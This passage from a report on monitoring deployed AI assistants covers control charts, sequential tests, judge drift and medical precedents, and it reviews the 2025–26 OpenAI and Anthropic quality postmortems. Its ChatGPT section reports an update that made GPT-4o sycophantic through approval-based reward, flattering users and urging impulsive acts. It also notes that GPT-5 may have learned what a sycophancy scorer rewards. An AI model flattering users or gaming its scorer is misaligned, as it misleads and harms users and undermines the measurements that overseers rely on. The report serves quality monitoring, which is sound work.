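and signals when the total passes a threshold, in this case 6. In the invented run below, the true rate rises to 1.3% at the start of day 4.

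| Day | Errors in 2,000 | Day's score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −1.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 18 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 24 | +0.30 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 30 | +1.89 | 3.29 |
| 7 | 22 | −0.23 | 3.06 |
| 8 | 29 | +1.63 | 4.68 |
| 9 | 25 | +0.57 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 28 | +1.36 | 6.61 (signal) |

No day's count came near the Shewhart limit of 34 errors. The CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the change began. In the lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) uses the day after the total was last zero. Here that is day 4, so the deployer can check what it released that day.

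Resetting a CUSUM to zero stops a long good spell from hiding a later decline. Surgeons often use a chart that keeps a running total of expected minus actual deaths without resetting, so a surgeon's earlier good results can offset later deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the two charts on 10,000 simulated series in which six patients in a row died after 93 ordinary operations. At patient 100, every CUSUM was over its limit, but only 32% of the running totals were.

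A CUSUM is best at detecting a small, lasting change, and the EWMA performs about as well. The Shewhart chart is best at detecting a large, abrupt change. If the error rate jumped to 2%, the Shewhart chart would signal on the first day about 85% of the time, while a CUSUM starting from zero would usually need a second day. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both charts.

### Speed against false alarms

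Every control chart will eventually signal even when nothing has changed. The average run length is the expected time until a chart signals. It should be long when the error rate is unchanged and short after a real change. A lower threshold shortens it in both cases. The table gives approximate figures for the worked example, counting only signals that the error rate has risen.

| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 1.3% |
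|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit at 2 standard deviations (1.44%) | 30 | 3 |
| Shewhart, limit at 3 standard deviations (1.67%) | 390 | 14 |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 100 | 4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.4 | 420 | 6 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 2,100 | 8 |

At a similar rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects the rise in less than half the time. For this kind of CUSUM, mathematicians have proved that the average time between false alarms is at least e raised to the power of the threshold. For a threshold of 6, that minimum is 403 days, although the actual average is about five times longer. Waiting two weeks for the Shewhart chart instead of eight days for the CUSUM would expose users to nearly 30,000 more errors.

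Bourazas cites a proof that no chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a change faster than a CUSUM tuned to exactly that change, but a deployer rarely knows the size of the change in advance. The CUSUM in the example would take about three months to detect a rise to 1.1%, because 22 errors a day still gives a slightly negative score.

Where to set the threshold depends on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. A false alarm every hundred days is acceptable if an engineer only has to read fifty outputs, but not if it means withdrawing the product.

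### A changing mix of questions

An error rate can rise because people ask harder questions. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If the share of hard questions grows to 16%, perhaps because a tax deadline is approaching, the overall rate rises to 1.3%, even though the assistant's error rate on each type of question hasn't changed.

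Surgeons face the same problem, since one who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them. Their remedy is risk adjustment, which compares each result with what was expected for that patient. The version that Steiner and Woodall recommend changes the CUSUM scores to

- faulty output: ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)]
- acceptable output: ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

where p is now the expected error rate for that kind of question, and R is the increase to detect, as a multiple of the odds. With R at 1.3, an error raises the total by about 0.25 whether the question was easy or hard. But a correct answer to a hard question lowers it about eleven times as much as a correct answer to an easy one. When hard questions become more common, these larger deductions cancel out the extra errors.

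Risk adjustment shows whether the assistant has got worse. But users still meet 30% more errors when the mix changes, so a deployer should also chart the unadjusted rate. It should not adjust for anything the assistant can influence. If a worse model makes conversations longer, and the deployer expects more errors in long conversations, the adjustment will hide part of the decline.

### Bristol and Shipman

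The best-known test of these methods comes from two British medical scandals. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used old records to find when a statistical alarm could have sounded. They used a test that adds up scores much as a CUSUM does, but without the reset at zero.

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, unusually many babies died after heart surgery in the years up to 1995. The test could have signalled after a national register of heart operations came out in 1991, but according to Mohammed and colleagues, outside action came only in 1998. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. Police caught him because he had forged a will badly. In his case the test could have signalled in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the choice of data and whom he was compared with.

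Shewhart charts give similar results. Mohammed and colleagues found that the death rate among Shipman's female patients aged 65 and over was outside the control limits in 1993 and again from 1995 to 1998. They also suggest that charts could have justified action at Bristol in 1987, but in their own analysis Bristol is inside the limits for 1984–87 and outside them only for 1991–95.

Both analyses began with people already known to have done harm, which makes detection look easier than it is. When investigators tried similar monitoring on other family doctors with only crude risk adjustment, many appeared to have high death rates for innocent reasons, such as looking after patients in care homes.

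*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* provides a fairer test because it covers everyone. It applied the same method to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts hospitals. The method raised six alerts at three hospitals over 83 hospital-years, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals. This suggests that false alarms were few, although the state's reports were also a statistical judgement and could have been wrong.

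### Correlated days

The run lengths in the table are correct only if each day's result is independent of the last. But a news story that causes errors on Monday will probably still cause them on Tuesday, and people ask different things at weekends. A CUSUM adds up bad days, so several in a row with a temporary cause look like a lasting change. Bourazas calculates that if half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 days will give one every 38.

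The usual remedy is to forecast each day's rate from the previous days and chart the forecast errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes real changes harder to detect, because the forecast adapts to them. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a lasting rise of 0.3 points would produce a forecast error of 0.3 points on the first day but only 0.15 points on each later day. Chang and Ghafariasl mention the cruder option of keeping only every tenth observation, which makes the chart ten times slower.

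Very large samples can make the chart signal changes too small to matter. If an LLM judge labelled 200,000 outputs a day, the upper Shewhart limit would fall to 1.07%. The true rate may well vary between 0.9% and 1.1% for no reason worth investigating, and the chart would signal repeatedly. Hospital statisticians deal with this by estimating ordinary variation from the baseline data instead of relying on the formula.

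### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Instead of using a control chart, many teams run an ordinary significance test on recent data and repeat it whenever new data arrives. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if run once, but each repetition adds another chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated such a test on simulated streams of LLM judge scores in which nothing changed, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of them.

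Sequential tests that stay valid at every look are easiest to understand as bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 1% to 1.3%. Each faulty output multiplies the gambler's money by 1.3, and each acceptable one multiplies it by 0.987/0.990, or about 0.997. If the rate is still 1%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.01 × 1.3 + 0.99 × (0.987/0.990) = 0.013 + 0.987 = 1

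Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The deployer can therefore check after every output and sound the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

This guarantee is stronger than a control chart's, since a chart will eventually give a false alarm. But the gambler loses money steadily while nothing is wrong, so if the rate rose after 30 uneventful days, this gambler would need about another month to recover the losses and reach $20.

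*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general framework for detecting changes with such bets. In effect, a new gambler starts at every moment, so one always starts just as the change happens. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, explains that combining the gamblers' money controls the average run length. The CUSUM is a special case, and its value is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money. The newer methods can also handle scores between 0 and 1 without assuming how those scores vary. But they still need a correct baseline, and the bets can become unfair if the error rate fluctuates around it.

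### Model updates and changing judges

A deployer that replaces its model may need a new baseline. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that when monitoring detects a lasting change in behaviour, old statistical guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt. But a new baseline counts any increase in errors caused by the update as normal. If the error rate began at 1% and every monthly update added 0.1 percentage points, a chart restarted after each update would usually have too little time to detect the increase. After a year the rate would be 2.2%.

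The deployer can avoid this by keeping the original baseline on a second chart. Before switching models, it can also run the old and new ones on the same day's questions, so that changes in the mix of questions don't affect the comparison. An update meant to improve a product can make it worse, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025.

The judge can change too, as MagicSchool found when a vendor's upgrade cut its measured accuracy overnight. That drop was obvious, but a subtler change in the judge would look like a decline in the product. Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors. Because the anchors and their labels stay the same, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed.

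One betting test monitors the product and another monitors the anchors. If both detect a change within a set window, the method attributes it to the judge, because a changed judge can no longer be trusted to measure the product. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of text summaries.

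Under this rule, if the product and the judge get worse at the same time, the product's decline goes unreported until someone has dealt with the judge. The experiments also used graded quality scores, which are more informative than rare yes-or-no errors. If a judge started wrongly flagging an extra 0.3% of acceptable outputs, the measured rate would rise from 1% to about 1.3%, but a set of 500 acceptable anchors would show only one or two extra flags, so a deployer that measures rare errors would need thousands of anchors.

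### Hundreds of charts at once

A single chart for a whole product can miss a decline that affects only some users. In Li's simulations, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whereas separate tests for each topic did. However, a deployer that keeps a chart for each combination of 20 topics and 10 languages will have 200 charts. If each one gives a false alarm every 400 days, the deployer will get a false alarm every two days. Splitting the daily sample of 2,000 would also leave each chart with ten outputs a day, or one error every ten days.

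England's healthcare regulator had this problem on a much larger scale when it monitored deaths in about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital trusts, potentially some 200,000 CUSUMs. Trying to prevent every false alarm would have made the system useless, so the regulator aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, below 10%. It pooled rare conditions into larger groups and chose a threshold that a chart would pass by chance about one time in a thousand. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

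People then checked whether each alert came from a recording error or an unusual mix of patients. Of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, including some from a separate system at Imperial College London, the regulator took up 42 with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that later became notorious for poor care, began setting off alerts in mid-2007. It repeatedly blamed them on how it coded its records, and an investigation began only in March 2008.

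### Clinical AI

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several cases in which the performance of medical AI declined slowly. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals stayed useful for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse. Over nine years, models for acute kidney injury remained good at ranking patients by risk, but the probabilities they gave drifted away from the actual rate of injury. A deployer that charted only how well the models ranked patients would have missed this drift.

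Language models can change as well. When researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This doesn't show that errors increased, because a changed answer may be a better one. Some of the changes were also probably due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

Most of this evidence documents the decline that a chart should detect, but gives little indication of whether charts in live use would detect it early enough to protect patients. Few products are likely to supply evidence on that point. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring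 after release.

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a change in the patients and for a change in the model's accuracy. The first test is easier to run because it needs no diagnoses to compare against, but patients can change without making the model less accurate. The second test needs correct diagnoses, which may arrive months later or never. With a chatbot, a reviewer can often check a date or a reference the same day.

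### Harm that was there from the start

A control chart compares a system with its own past, so it can't detect a fault that was already present when the deployer set the baseline. If a doctor like Shipman killed patients at a steady rate from the first year of the records, a chart of his own results would look stable, and only a comparison with other doctors would expose the excess deaths.

In the worked example, a constant error rate of 1% means 500,000 wrong answers a month, and the chart would treat them all as ordinary variation. The English regulator addressed this problem by comparing each hospital with other hospitals as well as with its own baseline. It could also test whether a hospital was worse than a level the regulator considered just tolerable. An AI deployer can compare languages, topics or competing models in the same way, but models trained on the same web pages may share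 a fault, and only a comparison with people who don't use an assistant would reveal it.

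## Two quality changes that monitoring missed

Control charts detect changes only in what a deployer chooses to measure. In 2025, changes at OpenAI and Anthropic made their assistants worse, but the companies' own tests showed nothing seriously wrong. Both companies later published postmortems explaining in detail what failed and why. Outsiders can't check these accounts against the companies' data, but both contain admissions that a company would have little reason to invent.

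### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The table is based on OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

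| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What the signals showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tested the update | Evaluations and user ratings looked good; some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| 24–25 April (Thursday and Friday) | Released it to all users | |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and user feedback | By Sunday, the model was clearly not behaving as intended |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage | |
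| 28 April | Began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours | |

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores used in training to determine which answers a model learns to repeat. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

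Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered subjects such as maths, coding and chat, but no evaluation used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI had also used people's approval to train the model, so the test was likely to repeat the mistake made in training.

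Approval can rise along with the harm, as it did in the Claude conversations that Anthropic studied. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 80% of the ordinary replies they rate and 90% of the flattering ones. If the share of flattering replies quadruples from 5% to 20%, overall approval rises from 80.5% to 82%, which a control chart would show as a slight improvement.

The expert testers were uneasy about the update, but mostly about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust good numbers over the testers' vague unease, which it now calls the wrong decision. The choice may have been more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

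Their unease was a good reason to count sycophantic replies before deciding. Suppose 3% of the old model's replies and 6% of the new one's were sycophantic. Labelling about 750 random replies from each side of the A/B test would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes a reply, this would take 125 hours. A control chart on live traffic would have helped much less, because at one point a day it would have had only three or four points by the time OpenAI recognised the problem.

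OpenAI adopted this kind of measurement within months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in a random sample of live replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. It had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and if the same scorer produced these figures, part of the fall could come from the model learning what that scorer rewards.

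### Claude's degraded answers

On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. Two more bugs followed in late August. The table gives the main dates from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What changed | What Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Routing bug begins, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | A few complaints, hard to tell from the usual ones |
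| 25–26 August | Two more bugs begin | More frequent and persistent complaints |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share work sends more requests astray | A surge in complaints, which staff don't at first connect with the change |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing bug affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic deploys the first fixes | |
| 12–18 September | Anthropic completes the remaining fixes | |

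One of the later bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other affected how Claude chooses words. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then picks from the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding these candidates sometimes gave completely wrong results, which could exclude the most likely one. An older workaround had hidden this fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

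The routing bug affected a much larger share of users than of requests. While it was active, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some users were also affected more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too.

For example, if 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8% are misrouted, 400 requests are affected. If those are scattered at random, about 330 people will have at least one. If they come in runs of 20, each from a single person, 20 people will get 20 suspect answers each. Only sampling by user would tell these cases apart.

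### Why Anthropic's tests and engineers missed the bugs

Anthropic's benchmarks didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code, sees the error message and corrects the line, it can still pass a test that checks only the finished program. But the user has waited longer and perhaps lost some confidence in the tool. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small decline is hard to see. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, because a test sent to a correctly configured server can't detect other requests being sent to the wrong one.

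The complaints were also confusing because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. With the word-choice bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. They therefore couldn't examine many of the faulty exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, and depended on the minority of users who sent examples. Anthropic thanked users in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

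An LLM judge could have measured the error rate without any engineer reading the conversations. Suppose the rate was normally 1% and the routing bug spoiled a quarter of the answers it affected. The rate for Sonnet 4 would have risen to about 1.2% on 5 August. With 2,000 correctly labelled answers a day, the CUSUM from the earlier example, which had a threshold of 6, would have taken about 16 days on average to signal. It would have signalled around 21 August, eight days before the bug became much worse. The deployer would have needed a separate chart for Sonnet 4.

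Comparing servers would have been faster if Anthropic had recorded which server wrote each answer. On the same assumptions, 200 ordinary requests would produce about 2 faulty answers on the correct servers and about 50 on the wrong ones, a difference large enough to see without a control chart. The stray Thai and Chinese characters would have been even easier to detect, because a simple program can count them in every answer. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

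Some faults call for ordinary software testing instead of statistics. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests. These tests automatically check that one piece of code gives the right result. A unit test could have suited the word-choice bug because the correct list of most likely words is known exactly, but it would have had to cover the settings in which the shortcut failed.

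### Similar failures in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but seven months later it published another postmortem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026.

| Change | Dates | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
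| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing; the bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| An instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing; a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they again looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation. Its staff often used a different build from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the public build. The reduction in reasoning effort differed from the other two mistakes because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality but misjudged how much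 users would mind.

If the share of tasks a model completes falls from 70% to 67%, a deployer needs to test each version on a separate set of about 3,800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a test of a few hundred tasks will still usually miss the drop.

Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Many of them were angry by then. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt the company had "gaslit" them in its responses to their complaints.

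OpenAI's 2026 case was harmless but lasted longer. Its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, complaints about overfamiliar replies led it to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few replies asked for the word to be included in the check. Its use had risen by 175%, but it was still too rare to seem alarming.

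OpenAI found the cause only months later, after mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4. It found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of replies written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which made them about 78 times as common in those replies as in the rest. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creatures in them, and the mentions had spread to replies that didn't use the personality. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often.

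Counting a word in live traffic easily detected this change once somebody had suggested the word. The delay came afterwards, because OpenAI judged the problem by how common it was rather than how fast it was growing. If the mentions were already concentrated in "Nerdy" replies in November, comparing personalities then might have led OpenAI to the reward signal before it trained further models.

### Failures that trigger no alert

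Users can easily notice flattery from a familiar assistant or a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Claude Code's users also check its work all day and know where to complain. An update that made an assistant get museum opening dates wrong slightly more often would be much harder to notice, and the companies' experience gives little reason to expect a surge of complaints.

Even a surge in complaints can be hard to interpret. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in August 2025. Some of that talk concerned a real bug. But Anthropic introduced unpopular weekly usage limits about three weeks after the release, around the time the later bugs appeared. Users annoyed by the limits may have been more willing to criticise the answers.

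In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to find out how often AI failures escape monitoring altogether, using 36 public failures from sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Bajaj calls a failure "incidental" if a known measurement would have revealed it but nobody had set it up. The flattery and the misrouted requests both fit this description.

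The 53% is weak evidence about AI failures in general. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 68%. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the evaluation system itself, which are silent by definition. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the cases alone. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure in all 20 cases they compared, but they did not compare whether an alert had fired. The dataset also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI.

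The selection of cases could bias the silent share in either direction. More than 80% of the cases were of high or critical severity, because minor failures seldom reach a court or a newspaper. Failures that an alert catches early may never become public, which would make the silent share look too high. Failures that nobody has discovered are also missing, and including them would raise the share.

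## Measuring effects on users with surveys, panels and experiments

A deployer can know exactly how many of its assistant's conversations go wrong without knowing how many users are affected. Suppose an assistant makes a harmful error in 1% of conversations, and each user has ten conversations a week. If errors occur at random, a user's chance of having none in a year's 520 conversations is 0.99^520, or about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of users experience at least one. If the errors always affect the same people, only 1% of users experience them, but they do so in every conversation.

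The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's conversations are in whether they contain an error. It is 0 when errors occur at random and 1 when they always affect the same users. Most products probably fall between these extremes. In the two middle rows of the table, users' individual error rates are assumed to follow a beta distribution, a standard model for quantities between 0 and 1.

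| Correlation ρ | Users with at least one error in a year | Average errors for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 47% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 42 |
| 1 | 1% | 520 |

Every row has the same total number of errors. In the first row the deployer needs a better model, while in the last it needs to find out what the affected 1% have in common, which might be a language or a disability. Anthropic couldn't tell which row best described the Claude conversations it audited, because it examined each transcript separately.

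### The design effect

The same correlation makes a sample less informative. If a deployer takes m conversations from each user, it has to divide the size of its sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The same formula earlier reduced ten LLM judges to the equivalent of 3.5. With 20 conversations from each of 1,000 users and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 20,000 conversations carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. If the error rate is 1%, the 95% interval is ±0.36 percentage points, compared with ±0.14 if all 20,000 were independent.

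Taking more conversations from the same people adds little information. A hundred from each of the 1,000 users would be equivalent to about 3,260 independent conversations, and the total could not exceed 3,333 however many each user contributed. Ten from each of 2,000 users would be equivalent to 5,400 and would require the same amount of labelling as the original sample.

Taking one conversation from each of 20,000 people is the best way to estimate the error rate alone, but it can't show whether the same users keep encountering errors. That requires at least two conversations from each person, and preferably several months of them.

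### Drawing and following a sample of people

User-level sampling starts from a list of users, such as every account active in January. Sampling conversations and then looking up who had them picks too many heavy users, since someone with 100 conversations a month is 50 times as likely to be drawn as someone with two. The deployer should draw the sample at the start of the period, because a sample drawn in December from the accounts still active would miss everyone who left, perhaps because of the harm. An account isn't always one person, because families share accounts and some people have several.

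Heavy users are worth sampling separately. Suppose 90 people have two conversations each, with a 1% error rate, and ten people have 100 each, with a 5% error rate. Then 4.4% of conversations go wrong, but the average user's error rate is 1.4%. A deployer can make heavy users a separate stratum, so that it can study them closely without distorting the figures for users as a whole.

The deployer then asks the sampled users for permission to link their conversations over, say, six months. Some will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. The deployer can partly check for this by comparing how often the two groups use the product, but people who use it equally often may still differ greatly in what they want to keep private.

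A panel is a group of people who are surveyed several times. A first round of questions before the change being studied gives each person a baseline, and later rounds show whether an effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants talked with a chatbot that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Measuring opinions only straight after the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect by a factor of more than two.

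Some panel members will stop answering. Suppose 100 people in a panel of 1,000 suffer some harm. If half of those 100 drop out and a fifth of the others do, the remaining 770 members will include 50 harmed people, and the measured share will be 6.5% instead of 10%.

Dropouts can also distort an experiment if more people leave one group than the other. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly on students preparing for GCSE science, an exam that English pupils take at about 16. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the second. The group without the tutor lost 33.2% of its students, and the group with it lost 27.7%. Students who had the tutor scored 2.56 marks higher on average. In the worst case, the extra students who stayed in the tutored group were its highest scorers. Removing them would cut the gain to roughly 1.4 marks,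 assuming a bell-shaped spread of scores, so unequal losses alone probably don't explain the result.

### Meta's survey of bad experiences

In October 2021 Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook who was then a consultant to Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about harm that the company's usual statistics missed. According to the email, reproduced in Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), 51% of Instagram's users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, 1% of those people had reported it, and 2% of the reports had led Instagram to take the content down. Out of a million users, that is 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and about 100 removals.

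The 51% appears to come from a survey in which Meta asked a random sample of users about five problems each, chosen at random from a list of 22. The list included bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also the app freezing and too many advertisements. Part of the gap between the survey and the reports is unsurprising, because few people would file an abuse report about an advertisement. But the share of users who had experienced any of the 22 problems must have been higher than 51%, because each user was asked about only five.

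Small choices in a survey can change its results a lot. Meta let people answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", because some would otherwise have counted older experiences as recent ones. Bejar's email wrongly stated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week. That was the share among those who had had at least one bad experience. About 54% of the age group had, so the share of the whole group was 13% (0.244 × 0.54), the figure that Meta's researchers later settled on.

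Bejar gave the US Senate another reason why reports were a poor guide. According to the *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), well over 90% of the problems that people reported before 2015 broke none of Facebook's rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. Someone told Bejar's daughter to "get back to the kitchen" under a post about cars, which upset her but was far from breaking a rule. Random sampling wouldn't have caught this harm, since a reviewer applying the company's rubric would have passed the comment.

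The number of reports also depended on the form. When Bejar's team first offered teenagers a series of questions about bullying, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. After the team rewrote the questions in teenagers' own terms and offered more useful help, 82% of users finished a longer version.

Bejar accuses Meta of favouring its prevalence figures over surveys of what people said they had experienced. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Meta spokesman calls it absurd to suggest that the two conflict and says the company acts on both. A deployer needs both, because a survey can find distress that no rubric describes but can't find errors that people haven't noticed, such as Google's wrong date for the Bob Marley museum.

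### Randomised comparisons and holdout groups

A survey can show that people who use an assistant more are worse off without showing that the assistant is the cause. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI tutoring website that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use for maths practice. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on an end-of-year test than similar students who used it less. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely scores are spread.) But the students who practised more may have been keener ones who would have done well anyway. Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who gets the tutor, so keen students end up in both groups.

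Software companies' A/B tests are comparisons of this kind, but they usually last only days or weeks, which is too short to measure an effect that depends on people changing their habits. The best-known precedent for measuring such effects is Google's research on how many advertisements to show beside search results. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) distinguish the effect during an experiment from the final effect, after users have changed their behaviour in response.

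Showing more advertisements brings in more money at first, so a short A/B test would have favoured it. But people gradually look at and click on advertisements less, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call "ads blindness" in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about their research, explains that this happens because the extra advertisements are of lower quality. Long experiments showed that fewer advertisements would earn more in the end, and Google halved the number on mobile searches.

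An experimenter can separate a learned habit from an immediate reaction by treating both groups alike at the end of the experiment. If people who saw many advertisements for three months still click less than the others once everyone sees the same number, they have learned to click less. A deployer could test an assistant the same way, by giving one group a flattering version for three months, returning everyone to the ordinary version, and seeing whether the first group still checks fewer of the assistant's answers.

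A holdout group is a small random share of users whom a company keeps on an old version for months while everyone else gets the changes. Meta gave its survey to both a holdout group and ordinary users, with enough people in each to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the newer features were less likely to report seeing disturbing violent images or having trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data.

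Holdouts suit diffuse harm because they show the combined effect of many changes that are each too small to detect. In the earlier example of monthly updates that each add 0.1 points to the error rate, a year-end comparison with the holdout would show a difference of 1.2 points. Both groups also experience the same news and tax deadline, so seasonal changes don't distort the result. However, the comparison shows only the total effect, and the deployer still has to work out which updates caused it.

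The smaller the effect, the more people an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting it in a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number required is about

people in each group = 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.37 requires about 120 people in each group, one of 0.1 requires 1,600, and one of 0.034 requires nearly 14,000. Few universities can afford the last of these. A deployer with 100 million users could find 14,000 in a holdout of 1%, even if only a few of them answered its questions.

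### Four weeks with ChatGPT

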